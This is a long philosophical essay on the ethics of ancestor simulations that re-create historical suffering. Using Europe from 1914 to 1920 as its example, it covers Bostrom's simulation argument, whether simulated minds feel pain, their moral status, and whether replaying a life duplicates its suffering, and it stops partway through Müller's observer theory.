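# The ethics of ancestor simulations that re-create historical suffering

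## What an ancestor simulation is, and the argument that we may be in one

An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation, run by a later civilization, of all or much of humanity's mental history, meaning what people saw, thought and felt. The simulated surroundings need only be detailed enough to keep those experiences coherent. Historians and epidemiologists already model battles and outbreaks on computers, but they represent each soldier or patient with only a few numbers. An ancestor simulation would reproduce the workings of each person's brain in such detail that the simulated people might be conscious.

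If simulated persons (human-like minds that exist only inside a simulation) were conscious, they would undergo the famines and bereavements in a faithful simulation of the past. The simulator, meaning whoever creates and runs the simulation, would have knowingly caused their suffering. Philosophers have asked whether this would be wrong and what could excuse it. They have also asked whether it has already happened because, according to one well-known argument, we may ourselves be simulated persons. In that case, a simulator caused the wars and plagues of our own history.

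A simulation of Europe from 1914 to 1920 is a useful example. It would include the trenches of the First World War, the massacres of civilians, and the influenza pandemic that began in 1918. Roughly 450 million people lived in Europe when the war broke out. Simulating all of them would require computing seven years of experience for most, and less for those who died during the period, such as a conscript killed at Verdun or a child who died of influenza in the week of the armistice.

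### Replays, variations and simulations of a few people

The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) for simulations run by a "posthuman" civilization, meaning one that has acquired most of the technology that physical law and the available material and energy allow. He included both simulations of such a civilization's own history and "variations thereof". For ethical purposes, it helps to separate simulations of the actual history from the variations.

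A replay repeats actual past lives exactly, so the same conscript goes over the top on the same morning and the same shell kills him. Computing power alone would not make this practical, because no archive records the state of a conscript's brain in 1916, and a simulator would have to recover it somehow. A variation simulates a history like ours with different people or events. The war might begin a year late, or begin on time among 450 million people who never lived. Variations are much easier than replays because they need only plausible people.

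A simulator could also save computation by modelling only a few people in full. One interested only in the decisions of the German high command might simulate a few dozen officers and fill the trenches with what Bostrom calls shadow-people, modelled just well enough that the officers notice nothing odd. The extreme case is the "me-simulation", which contains a single mind. It is unclear how much less computation a shadow-person would need than a fully simulated one, and Bostrom adds that it is not obvious that anything could behave exactly like a human being and yet lack experience. Because a complete simulation holds about 100 billion lives, most simulated people would live in me-simulations only if these outnumbered complete simulations by about 100 billion to one.

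Simulations of intermediate size raise a problem of their own. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024) that simulating someone who remembers a long conversation with a friend in another city requires a detailed model of that friend, whose own memories require models of further people, and so on. He allows that simulators might manage with a fairly isolated population in some historical era. But Europe in 1914 was not isolated, since soldiers came from India, Senegal and Canada and got letters from home. Even a simulation that covered only Europe would need to represent the people writing those letters in some way.

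Chalmers therefore expects simulations to be either large, covering much of the Earth, or tiny, such as one person in a room thinking for a few minutes. Tiny ones would need far less computing power. But a large simulation contains billions of people, so even with a million tiny simulations for every large one, the large ones would still hold about a thousand times as many people. He tentatively puts the chance that we live in a small simulation, if we live in one at all, at perhaps one in ten. If he is right about the numbers, most of the people the practice might harm would live in large simulations, where whole populations go through the war together.

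### The assumption about minds, and the cost

Bostrom's argument that we may be simulated openly assumes substrate-independence, the thesis that a computer running the right processes would be conscious, whatever it is made of. He needs only a modest version of the thesis, that copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance at the level of individual synapses, would in fact produce experience. This does not have to be a necessary truth, and a program that merely behaves like a human being does not have to be conscious. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts even this version. He suspects that experience depends on specifically biological processes, such as electrical oscillations in living neurons, which a computer would represent but not have. Chalmers replies that the parts of a computer really do affect one another in such patterns, and that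 the pattern is probably what matters.

Under this assumption, Bostrom takes the computing power needed to simulate a mind to be what is needed to simulate its brain. Scaling up from the retinal circuitry that sharpens contrast gives about 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain. Counting synapses and how often they fire gives 10^16 to 10^17. Sensory input, at about 10^8 bits per second, adds very little.

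The surroundings can be sketchy because the simulator only has to keep the people inside from noticing irregularities. In the European case, the simulator could leave out the interior of the Earth, store the stars in compressed form, and generate the bacteria under an army doctor's microscope only when he looked. If something went wrong, the simulator could edit the memory of anyone who noticed, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

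Bostrom estimates that simulating the mental history of humankind would take roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. He multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. The product of these factors is 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, about ten times his figure. The mistake makes little difference, since he says that an error of several orders of magnitude would not matter much.

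It would not matter because the computers that might run the simulation are so large. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform about 10^42 operations per second. That figure comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury and deserves some caution, but it can be roughly checked. The engineer Eric Drexler has outlined a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting power supply and cooling, that would perform 10^21 instructions per second. Reaching 10^42 would take 10^21 such cubes, which would fill a block about a hundred kilometres on a side. A planet has room for that, though nobody has shown how to cool it.

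By Bostrom's total, a single planetary computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind with less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. By the corrected total, it would need at most about fifteen millionths. Simulating Europe from 1914 to 1920 would mean simulating some 450 million people for seven years, or about 10^17 seconds of experience. That would take 10^31 to 10^34 operations, which the same machine could finish in at most a hundred-millionth of a second. If these figures are even loosely right, the computing power required would not stop a posthuman simulator from running the war once or a million times.

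Several critics have disputed the estimate of the computing power required by assuming a much more detailed simulation than it covers. A 2025 paper by Vazza on astrophysical constraints, for instance, concludes that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Bostrom (2025) replies in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that such calculations assume a fully comprehensive simulation, whereas his argument needs only one that looks right from inside. A simulator with fixed computing resources could also run far more simulations if they were simplified, so most simulated people would live in the simplified kind.

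### The simulation argument

The argument itself is a piece of counting. Consider all civilizations that reach roughly our level of technology. Let f_P be the fraction of them that survive to become posthuman, N the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilization runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman. Each civilization then contributes H unsimulated people on average, and f_P × N × H simulated ones. The fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

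f_sim = (f_P × N × H) / (f_P × N × H + H)

and H cancels. (The cancelling assumes that civilizations which run simulations had about as many people beforehand as those which do not. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a repair for this gap in 2011.)

The average N hides two separate matters, whether a civilization wants to run ancestor simulations and how many it runs if it does. Bostrom accordingly writes N as f_I × N_I. Here f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running such simulations, or that contain at least some individuals with the interest and the resources, and N_I is the average number that these interested civilizations run. That gives

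f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

Suppose that f_P = 0.1, f_I = 0.1 and N_I = 1,000. Their product is 10, so f_sim is 10/11, or about 91%. Counting gives the same result. Out of 100 civilizations, ten become posthuman, and one of those ten is interested in running ancestor simulations. It runs 1,000 simulations of a history like its own. There are then 1,000 simulated histories and 100 real ones, so ten out of every eleven people live in a simulated history.

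Now let only one posthuman civilization in 10,000 take an interest. The product falls to 0.01 and f_sim to about 1%. But if the interested ones run a million simulations each instead of a thousand, the product is 10 again and the fraction returns to 91%. Given the cost estimate, N_I could be far larger than a million. Only an f_P or an f_I very close to zero could then keep f_sim low, and Bostrom concludes that at least one of three alternatives must hold:

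1. Almost no civilization at our level becomes posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilization runs ancestor simulations, whether because of bans or because nobody there any longer wants to.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The definition of f_I makes the second alternative hard to satisfy. It holds only if almost no posthuman civilization has even a few wealthy people who want to re-create the First World War and are free to do it, and disapproval by posthuman governments would not be enough to ensure that.

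Bostrom moves from the third alternative to a conclusion about ourselves through a "bland indifference principle". It holds that if a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing we know makes our own experiences more or less likely to be simulated than anyone else's, then we should believe to degree x that we live in one. He compares this to carrying a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effects. If 91% of the population carried the sequence, an untested person should be 91% confident of carrying it, however much her life differs from those of other carriers. In the worked case, a nurse in a Paris ward in 1918 who knew the numbers should think it ten times more likely that she is simulated than that she is not.

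Bostrom considers the suggestion that we might be living before any simulations exist, and replies that people in every generation could say so. If simulated people eventually far outnumber everyone else, almost everyone who guesses that they live before the simulations will be wrong.

The argument does not establish the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we live in a simulation. Someone can accept every step above and still hold that humanity will die out before it can run ancestor simulations.

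### Objections, and how the argument stands

Chalmers broadly accepts the reasoning but thinks the list of alternatives is too short. The *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement to his 2022 book on virtual worlds, use the phrase "sim blocker" for anything that prevents simulated people from greatly outnumbering unsimulated people. Extinction and unwillingness to run simulations are two such blockers. Others are that intelligent or conscious simulated people are impossible, that they take too much computing power, or that simulators deliberately make only simulations without consciousness.

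The formula also leaves out some unsimulated people. Posthumans might re-enact human history physically, with biological humans on planets they had made habitable. Soldiers in a re-enacted war would suffer just as much, but counting them would lower f_sim. In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers reduces the argument to two premises: if there are no sim blockers, most humanlike beings are simulated; and if most humanlike beings are simulated, we probably are.

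Brian Weatherson objected to the second of those steps in 2003. On some theories, a person's evidence includes the real table in front of her, not only how it looks. A simulated person would then have different evidence from ours, so we could infer nothing about our own case from the fraction of people who are simulated. The *Online Appendices for Reality+* replies with the example of a zoo visitor who knows that nine out of ten apparent zebras in zoos are holograms. She should be 90% confident that the one before her is a hologram, even if it is real. Most theorists who count the real zebra as evidence also allow that other knowledge can override it. The reply seems sound, at least for anyone who already accepts that most people like us are simulated.

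Estimates of the probability that we are in a simulation vary considerably. Bostrom proposed dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three alternatives, which gives the simulation hypothesis about a third. A few years later he told John Tierney of the New York Times that his gut feeling was 20%, for the August 2007 column *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch*. The 2025 FAQ uses the phrase "substantial probability" and gives no number. Chalmers has put the probability at roughly 25%, while Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who has written often on the subject, considers the hypothesis highly improbable.

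Even the lower estimates are not negligible. Godfrey-Smith doubts that simulated brains would be conscious and that anyone would bother to make many of them. Chalmers replies that if each doubt has a 10% chance of being mistaken, and the two are independent, there is still a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated.

Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, finds the usual argument for the simulation hypothesis weak and offers a stronger one. The usual argument requires us to be confident that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. Bostrom himself gives that a probability of only about one third, and if we are in a simulation, we have little evidence about how many people live at the unsimulated level, the physical world that contains the first computer in any chain of simulations. Thomas instead asks what we should expect if we are not simulated.

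His example supposes that, if I am unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that no simulations of people like us ever exist and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. We can give nine units of probability to "no simulations, and I am unsimulated" and one unit to "simulations exist, and I am unsimulated". Where simulations exist, there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one, so "simulations exist, and I am simulated" must get 100 units. The odds that I am simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or ten to one, even though the example started with only a 10% chance of simulations.

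Thomas recognizes that the weak point of his argument is the choice of whom to count. He counts people on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth, so a million simulations of Europe ending in 1920 would not make anyone who remembers 1921 more likely to be simulated. A harder problem is that our universe is apparently billions of years old and mostly lifeless, whereas a simulator would probably fake most of that. If the class includes only people whose world really is like this, few simulated people belong to it. If it also includes people whose world only appears this way, we have left out evidence that we are unsimulated. Thomas tentatively answers that we can rely only on how the world appears, and a simulation would reproduce the appearance. Even if he is right, the high expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people still depends on Bostrom's claims about computing power and on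 a guess about what our descendants will want, neither of which Thomas examines closely.

Thomas also disputes the common intuition, shared by Bostrom, that if we ever ran ancestor simulations ourselves, we would have to conclude that we live in one. Suppose the unsimulated world runs 100 simulations, each of these runs 100 more, and those run none. Then 99% of all worlds contain no simulations, and finding some in our own would count against our being simulated.

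Keith Raymond Harris makes the most direct case for the second alternative in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*. Simulated civilizations might build simulations of their own, and each layer adds to the load on the finite computers at the unsimulated level. A civilization that cannot tell whether it is simulated therefore takes a risk when it creates simulated conscious people. Its simulation, or one that those people later build, might overload the computers running it, or might lead someone at a lower level to shut the whole branch off first. Preston Greene had already described this danger in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*. Harris infers that posthumans will abstain from running such simulations out of self-preservation, whatever their morals. To the objection that humans tolerate nuclear weapons and climate change, he replies that in those cases each state does better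 by defecting, whereas any civilization protects itself by abstaining alone.

This probably does not bring f_I close enough to zero. One heedless civilization in 10,000 is enough to keep it too high if that civilization runs millions of simulations, and only a few of its members need to be heedless. In response to a related objection about the computing power that nested simulations would need, Bostrom suggests that simulators could stop simulated civilizations from using too much, or end them once they do. Most civilizations would then be simulated and never run genuine simulations themselves. This would save the simulators computing power, but it tends to confirm the danger that Harris describes for a civilization that may itself be simulated.

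His argument is stronger against some simulations than others. One that covers Europe from 1914 to 1920 and then stops contains nobody who could build a computer of the required kind, so it cannot contain further simulations, and by the estimate above it adds little load itself. Harris mentions simulations with shorter histories among the substitutes that need less computing power, though he has in mind ones without conscious beings. The self-interested reason to abstain is strongest for simulations that run up to the present and beyond, where people like us would be, and it gives much less protection to people simulated only for the war years.

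## Felt suffering, depicted suffering and false memories

The simulator's self-interest gives little protection to people simulated only for the war years, so it matters a good deal whether anyone in such a simulation would feel the war. Felt suffering is pain or distress that a conscious being undergoes. Depicted suffering is pain that a film, a novel or a computer model represents without anyone undergoing it, as when an actor plays a soldier dying of gas at Ypres. A simulation of Europe from 1914 to 1920 could contain either kind or both, depending mainly on what the simulator chose to model.

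### From casualty figures to simulated brains

The crudest such simulation would track only totals. A model of the 1918 influenza might divide the population of Paris into the healthy, the infected, the recovered and the dead, and update the number in each group every day. When the number of dead rises by a thousand, nothing in the computer represents any one of those people, let alone their fever or fear. Dividing the totals further by age, district or regiment does not change this.

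A more ambitious simulator could give each soldier a program that produces what a conscript would say and do, without modelling a conscript's brain. Chalmers considers advanced language models as programs of this kind. Schwitzgebel has already built one that imitates the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and some people could not tell its writing from his, though the test used only small samples of text. A later system might write a convincing letter home about the cold and the rats. It is much harder to say whether anything in the computer would feel cold than it was for the influenza totals.

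The most detailed simulation would reproduce each person's brain down to the individual synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another. When shrapnel hit the conscript's leg, the simulated nerves there would fire, the activity would spread through the model as it does through a living brain, and he would scream as a result, even though the simulator never programmed him to.

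One simulation could mix these levels. Chalmers imagines a simulator that models a person's family and close friends in full, those people's friends in less detail, and everyone further out as stock images and statistics. He finds it unclear how the fully modeled people would interact with the sketchy ones.

### Whether a simulated brain would feel pain

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) presents the reasoning of two supporters of whole brain emulation, the project of copying a particular brain into software. Anders Sandberg describes scanning a brain and building a model with essentially the same internal causal structure. Tyler Bancroft says neuroscientists generally accept that consciousness is a property or product of the brain, which processes information through the combined activity of its cells. He argues that because those cells obey the laws of physics, mathematics can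 represent them as precisely as we like, and a computer can solve the equations. He concludes that a computer can simulate the activity of a whole brain, and that we have to consider the possibility that the simulation is conscious.

Bancroft claims only a possibility because his steps do not guarantee that the activity matters rather than the material. That thesis is called substrate-independence, and the usual reason for accepting it is functionalism. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, traces functionalism to Hilary Putnam, who proposed in 1967 that the role a mental state plays defines it better than its physical make-up. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that makes the sufferer cry out, guard the wound and want it to stop. Anything in such a state is in pain, whether or not it has neurons.

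Chalmers supports the functionalist view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace the neurons of a man with a wounded leg, one at a time, with electronic parts that exchange the same signals with their neighbours. The overall activity of his brain stays the same, so he goes on complaining about his leg. If only living neurons can produce pain, the pain must either vanish when surgeons replace one particular neuron or fade while he sincerely insists that it is as bad as ever. Neither seems likely. Godfrey-Smith doubts that anyone could make such replacements without changing the man's behaviour. Chalmers answers that the behaviour need only remain humanlike, without anomalies such as patients reporting that their experiences are fading, and he thinks surgeons may be able to try it in the coming decades.

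In HedWeb's *Objections*, David Pearce, a philosopher who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, writes that there is no evidence that simulated people would have experiences, any more than simulated hurricanes feel wet. By this analogy, a computer could simulate the firing of a man's neurons without producing any pain, just as it can simulate a storm without wetting the room.

Functionalists reply that whether a simulation has a property depends on the property. Wetness requires water, but a computer that simulates a game of chess has played a game of chess, and a simulated calculator really adds. The hurricane analogy supports Pearce's view only if pain is more like wetness than like chess, which is the point in dispute. Pearce himself uses chess to make the opposite point. The material of the pieces makes no difference to the game, and he suspects that the felt quality of an experience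 may be just as incidental to the brain's computations. If so, copying the computations would not guarantee copying the feeling.

He also points out that machines beat the world chess champion without being conscious, while some very stupid animals suffer horribly. This is a good reason not to infer feeling from skill, so we shouldn't assume that a fluent imitation of a conscript feels anything. It is a weak reason to doubt that a synapse-level model is conscious, because nobody infers that model's consciousness from its skill.

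Two of his other doubts concern what simulated people would feel, if they felt anything. Experience in a computer might differ from ours as much as dreaming differs from waking. Simulated conscripts might then have a different experience from the real ones, and it could be worse as easily as better. Pearce adds that a computation lasting milliseconds will not feel like one lasting millennia. By the earlier estimate, a planetary computer would simulate the whole war in a hundred-millionth of a second or less. A functionalist can answer that everything in a simulated conscript's mind speeds up by the same factor, including his sense of time, so a night in a shell hole would still seem to last a night.

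The objections about material are harder to answer. Pearce speculates that the unity of experience may depend on quantum effects in living brains, which an ordinary computer would lack. He concedes that the idea requires consciousness to be a basic feature of nature, and that most scientists would not accept this. Eric Mandelbaum, whose criticisms Chomanski summarizes, raises a less exotic possibility, that consciousness arises from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. A simulation would then have to copy the brain in much finer detail. A posthuman simulator could manage that, since a million times more computation for each brain would occupy a planetary computer for about a hundredth of a second at most. But the extra detail would not help if consciousness requires the chemistry itself.

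An older objection applies to functionalism in general. As Elamrani recounts, Ned Block imagined a hundred billion people with radios, each playing the part of one neuron, who together reproduce the organization of a human brain. It seems absurd that the crowd as a whole could have a toothache. It is not clear how much weight this intuition deserves, because a hundred billion cells exchanging signals do not sound like something that could have a toothache either.

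Pearce says none of his points is decisive, since we do not understand consciousness, and Chalmers considers the biological views serious possibilities. Both sides argue mostly from thought experiments. On the present evidence, a simulation at the level of synapses has a substantial chance of containing real pain. For a simulation that only imitates behaviour, the chance is smaller and hard to estimate.

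### Shadow-people

The shadow-people who fill out a simulation's background only appear to suffer. Chalmers, like Bostrom, doubts that such figures could pass for human without feeling anything.

How much detail a shadow-person needs depends on how closely fully simulated people observe them. The *Online Appendices for Reality+* give the example of a bowl of melting ice. If nobody watches it for a day, the simulator needs only the water's final temperature. If someone watches, the simulator needs a model of the melting, and if someone films it for later analysis, it needs a far better model. The same would apply to people. A farmer whom no fully simulated person ever meets can be an entry in a census, and a sniper in the opposite trench can be a helmet and a rifle shot. But a friend who shares a dugout for two years has to remember what he said last winter, take offence, and change as the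 war wears him down. A program that can do this is doing much of what a mind does. The figures who most plausibly feel nothing are therefore those who hardly appear, and the longer a figure spends in close company with fully simulated people, the more doubtful it is that the figure feels nothing.

Whether shadow-people feel anything affects how many sufferers a small simulation contains. Suppose a simulator runs the war around a single German staff officer and makes everyone else a shadow-person. If shadow-people feel nothing, the simulation contains one sufferer instead of the 450 million in a full simulation. If those close to him do feel, there may be hundreds, and the simulator may not know they are there. Even if shadow-people feel nothing, running the officer's war 450 million times (the counterpart, for wartime Europe, of Bostrom's 100 billion) would produce as many sufferers as a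 full simulation, and a simulator might do this if each run takes little computing power.

### Pain that is only remembered

Bostrom also raises the possibility that a simulator might skip parts of people's lives and give them false memories of what they would typically have experienced. He mentions this as a farfetched solution to the problem of evil, in which there is no suffering in the world and all memories of it are illusions. In the European case, the simulation could start on the morning after the armistice, with everyone remembering four years of war that nobody had lived through. The men would describe the Somme just as survivors did, and the dead would exist only in other people's memories.

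According to one hypothesis, no one ever suffers and all memories of suffering are false. Bostrom points out that a person can take this seriously only when not suffering. A woman with a toothache knows the hypothesis is false. The next day she may wonder whether she ever had the toothache, but she can refute it again by biting her tongue. Present pain cannot refute the weaker claim that much of the suffering we remember never took place.

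The weaker claim has other difficulties. Chalmers argues that a simulator needs a detailed model of a friend to produce memories of conversations with that friend, and the same point applies to memories of a bombardment. It suggests that the surest way to make a lifelike memory of three days under shellfire would be to put a simulated man through them. The simulator might then adapt that memory for thousands of others, which would greatly reduce the suffering without removing it. Perhaps a posthuman simulator could compose such memories without anyone having the experience first, and nobody knows enough about memory to rule this out.

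The gaps would also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a nurse in Paris watches a delirious patient scream, and the simulator has skipped the patient's mental life but not hers. The patient would then be screaming without experiencing anything, which would make the patient the kind of shadow-person that Bostrom doubts is possible. The simulator could avoid this by skipping the whole ward at once, but it would then have to make everyone's memories agree with one another and with the diaries, scars and graves.

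False memories can also cause suffering. A mother who remembers her child dying of influenza grieves now, even if the child never existed, and a veteran who wakes from a nightmare about a gas attack is really frightened. Starting the simulation after the armistice would spare its people from being wounded, but a good part of the war's suffering came afterwards, and the false memories would cause it.

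### Consciousness without suffering

In *Reality+*, Chalmers separates the question of whether simulated people would feel pain from the question of whether they would matter morally. He imagines an intelligence agency that builds simulated humans with working brains and tortures them to study their reactions. The natural response is that this would be horrific if they are conscious and suffer, and perhaps acceptable if they are not conscious. He then asks what gives a being moral status, that is, what makes its welfare count for its own sake.

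In one of his thought experiments, a runaway trolley will kill a conscious human unless the driver diverts it onto five zombies. In philosophy, zombies are beings as much like us as possible but with no experience at all. Most of the people he has polled would divert the trolley. Their answers suggest that consciousness matters a great deal, but perhaps only because conscious beings can suffer and enjoy things. Jeremy Bentham held a view of this kind in the eighteenth century, and Peter Singer has defended one in his work on animals.

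Chalmers tests that view with what he calls philosophical Vulcans, a more extreme version of the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. A Vulcan sees, hears and thinks consciously but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or distress. It may still want to advance science or help those around it. If moral status required the capacity to suffer or feel pleasure, it would be acceptable to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work. Chalmers finds this monstrous and concludes that moral status depends on consciousness instead.

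Chalmers's later paper *Sentience and Moral Status* adds an argument that depends less on that one reaction. It concerns people whose joys and pains are all tiny. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why losing the last trace of feeling should make them worthless. If they matter only a fraction as much, then actual people with a narrow emotional range matter less than excitable ones, a conclusion he rejects.

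Declan Smithies argues that a being without feelings has no real reason to act. Chalmers replies that neuroscientists distinguish the brain's systems for wanting from those for liking, and that a Vulcan who judges science important has a reason to pursue it. Smithies also imagines a blob on the ocean floor whose only experience is an occasional sense of brightness, and says the blob clearly does not matter morally. Chalmers is less sure, but allows that bare sensation may not be enough for a being to matter. That would not be grounds for dismissing simulated people, since they would think and act as well as sense.

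If the simulated Europeans were Vulcans, they would go through the war without any felt suffering, even from cold or shrapnel. On Singer's view, the simulator would do them no wrong, while on Chalmers's view killing them would be about as serious as killing ordinary people. *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), a blog post prompted by a talk of Chalmers's, takes a position in between. It argues that a life without feeling may contain nothing basically good or bad, but that this lack may itself be bad for the Vulcans, and that we would have strong reason to give them feelings if we could. By that reasoning, a simulator who built people without feelings to spare them the suffering of the war would also have deprived them of something. Vulcans would also be poor copies of the Europeans of 1914, because they show neither anger nor joy.

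If copied human brains are conscious at all, they would feel fear and pain, because they contain the processes that produced those feelings in the originals. Chalmers concludes that people simulated this way have the same moral status as ordinary humans, and that it would be wrong to kill five of them to save one of us. He asks anyone who finds this unreasonable to imagine that we are simulated and that our simulators are considering whether to kill five of us to save one of their own.

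### What a simulator who cannot tell should assume

A posthuman simulator might understand consciousness well enough to know which of its creatures feel, and it should then act on that knowledge. If it does not, asking them will tell it little. A program built to talk like a conscript will say its leg hurts whether or not it feels pain. The same words from a synapse-level model are better evidence because the model produces them the way our brains do, though Pearce would still not accept them as proof.

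Sander Beckers, Thomas Metzinger and John Basl have argued, as Chomanski reports, that researchers who build artificial minds might create suffering on an enormous scale by mistake. The researchers might not be able to tell when a mind had become conscious, or what sort of consciousness it had, and so would not know there was anything to stop. Whoever simulates a war has less of an excuse, because they copy the causes of pain deliberately and are unsure only whether the copying has worked.

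Uncertainty about whether simulated people feel matters more when there are many of them. Chalmers doubts that zombies matter, but he thinks that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that they matter as much as conscious chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies rather than one chicken. Suppose a simulator thinks there is only a 10% chance that people simulated at the level of synapses feel. If it weighs harms by their probability, simulating Europe's 450 million people is as bad as putting 45 million through the war for certain, and each further run adds the same amount of expected harm.

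This reasoning gives no grounds for worrying about a table of casualties. Even if there is a minute chance that the table feels pain, nothing about it makes pain more likely than pleasure. With a copied brain, there is a specific reason to expect agony at the moments when the original was in agony. If the 90% chance that nobody feels anything makes the suffering count for less, it also makes the happiness count for less in the same proportion. A simulator that hopes to justify the war years by the good lives in them therefore gains nothing by doubting that its people are conscious.

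The safest assumption therefore depends on what the simulator has built. The simulator should assume that people modelled at the level of synapses feel what the originals felt. It should assume the same of any shadow-person who can pass for human in long and close company, because neither Bostrom nor Chalmers is confident that such a figure could lack consciousness. It can assume that the entries in the census feel nothing.

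## Whether replaying a past life adds new suffering

Suppose a conscript died at Verdun in 1916, a later simulator replays his last day exactly, synapse by synapse, and the simulated brain feels what the original felt. The simulated conscript then waits through a bombardment and bleeds to death in a shell hole. The simulator might argue that this does no harm, because the world already contained that day of pain.

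Bostrom (2006) distinguishes two answers in *Quantity of experience*. Duplication is the thesis that two identical copies of a conscious brain have two streams of experience, so exactly replaying a conscript's day of agony adds a second day of agony. Unification is the thesis that the two brains share a single experience, so the replay adds no suffering. Both theses concern the number of experiences rather than personal identity, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people might share one. We can therefore count the pain without deciding whether the replayed conscript is the same person as the original.

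### The case for duplication

Bostrom thinks the dispute is more than verbal, even though both sides agree on the physical facts, because the two answers have different consequences for what we should do. Someone about to copy a brain in severe pain has a strong reason to stop if Duplication is true, but that reason disappears if Unification is true, because the copy then adds no pain. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing a person could become less wrong because an exact copy of her resulting brain state exists somewhere else.

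The consequences are worse if the universe is infinite, as he thought cosmological data suggested. Random processes have some chance of producing any given human brain state, so in an infinite universe every possible brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do. Under Unification, nobody could therefore cause or prevent any pain. The problem is milder under Duplication because, although adding one pain to infinitely many does not raise the total, a torturer would still have caused an experience that would not otherwise have occurred.

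Bostrom's other main argument is that, in a universe containing every possible experience, Unification would stop measurements from serving as evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang, at about 2.7 kelvin. Some deceived observers in such a universe would read 3.1 instead. Our reading still supports 2.7 because, if that is the true figure, far more observers see 2.7 than see 3.1. But Unification counts each distinct experience only once, however many observers have it. There would presumably be as many distinct experiences of one reading as of the other, so our reading would not favor either figure.

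He also finds it counterintuitive that, under Unification, your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that has never occurred elsewhere, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that has. This is not quite fair, because a defender of Unification can say that your experience never stops and that you merely share it with another brain. But Unification still has an odd moral consequence. The conscript's pain would add no new suffering as long as the replay matched 1916, but if a rounding error made his pain slightly different, the simulator would be causing new suffering.

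In an April 2008 email discussion of the paper, Bruno called the argument from infinity "wishful thinking". He held that ethics still matters even if all experiences occur, because some histories are rare and others common among the infinitely many possible computations. He is right that a thesis can be true even if it makes ethics pointless. But Bostrom suggests that the ethical consequences are part of what the thesis means. If so, it is reasonable to judge the thesis by them. And the argument about evidence does not depend on ethics.

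The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only defender of Unification whom Bostrom found in print. Zuboff imagines two identical brains on an operating table, receiving identical inputs, while someone swaps matching parts one at a time until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of the brains, no single swap moves you across the table, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two lumps of brain matter throughout, each with its own experience, whether we say that they changed places or exchanged their parts.

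### Counting copies inside a computer

Duplication requires a way to count copies. The online post *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes an "Ignore-Copies" view, which holds that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and so cannot matter. In the online discussion *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, one commenter compares two identical simulations of a person with a single simulation on a computer whose transistors are twice as large. The larger computer uses as much material as the two smaller ones combined, so it is not obvious why dividing that material between two computers should double the experience.

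Bostrom answers with a thought experiment, applied here to a computer made of copper wires that is running the conscript's last day. First, an imaginary plane is drawn down the middle of every wire, where no current happens to cross. Then a thin sheet of insulation is placed along the plane, and finally the two halves are pulled apart. There is one experience at the start and, if Duplication is true, two at the end. The second must begin when the insulation is added, because drawing an imaginary plane changes nothing and the halves already work independently before they are moved apart. Before the insulation is added, current blocked in the upper half of a wire would flow around through the lower half, whereas afterwards each half responds only to its own inputs. By this test, the computer with large transistors is one computer and supports one experience.

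The test also covers partial copies. Doubling every logic gate for reliability and merging the outputs after each step does not double the pain, because a single gate does far too little to support an experience. But if two sets of circuits run independently during the afternoon bombardment and merge their outputs after each step for the rest of the day, the conscript's afternoon happens twice and the rest of his day once. By the same reasoning, a simulator who computes the day once and shows the recording to a thousand historians adds only one day of suffering.

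If a computer's gates gave the correct output 99% of the time, a whole run could come out right by luck. If the gates' outputs were pure chance, a lucky run would only imitate the program. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability between the two, so he concludes that its quantity falls gradually and that a machine might support, for example, 0.85 of a mind. The pain would feel equally bad, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has it than when two do. This puzzle arises with a single run on a single computer, so it is a problem for Unification as well as Duplication.

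### The closed-simulation argument

Duplication and Unification both assume that the first run of a computation can bring an experience into the world. The physicist Markus Müller rejects that assumption in *Law without law* (2019). In his theory, an observer at a given moment is an abstract pattern of information, represented as a finite string of 0s and 1s. The string covers everything in the observer's memory and current perception, conscious or not. Strings are mathematical objects, like numbers, so nobody can create or destroy one. A single law gives the chance of each possible next state, based only on the current state.

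The law comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the simplicity of a string by the length of the programs that produce it. Suppose we feed a universal computer a random program, choosing each bit by a coin flip. Let M(x) be the chance that the output begins with the string x. Each program that produces such an output contributes 2 to the power of minus its length, so a program ten bits shorter contributes about a thousand times as much. An observer in state x then has the following chance of experiencing y next, where xy is x followed by y:

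P(y | x) = M(xy) / M(x)

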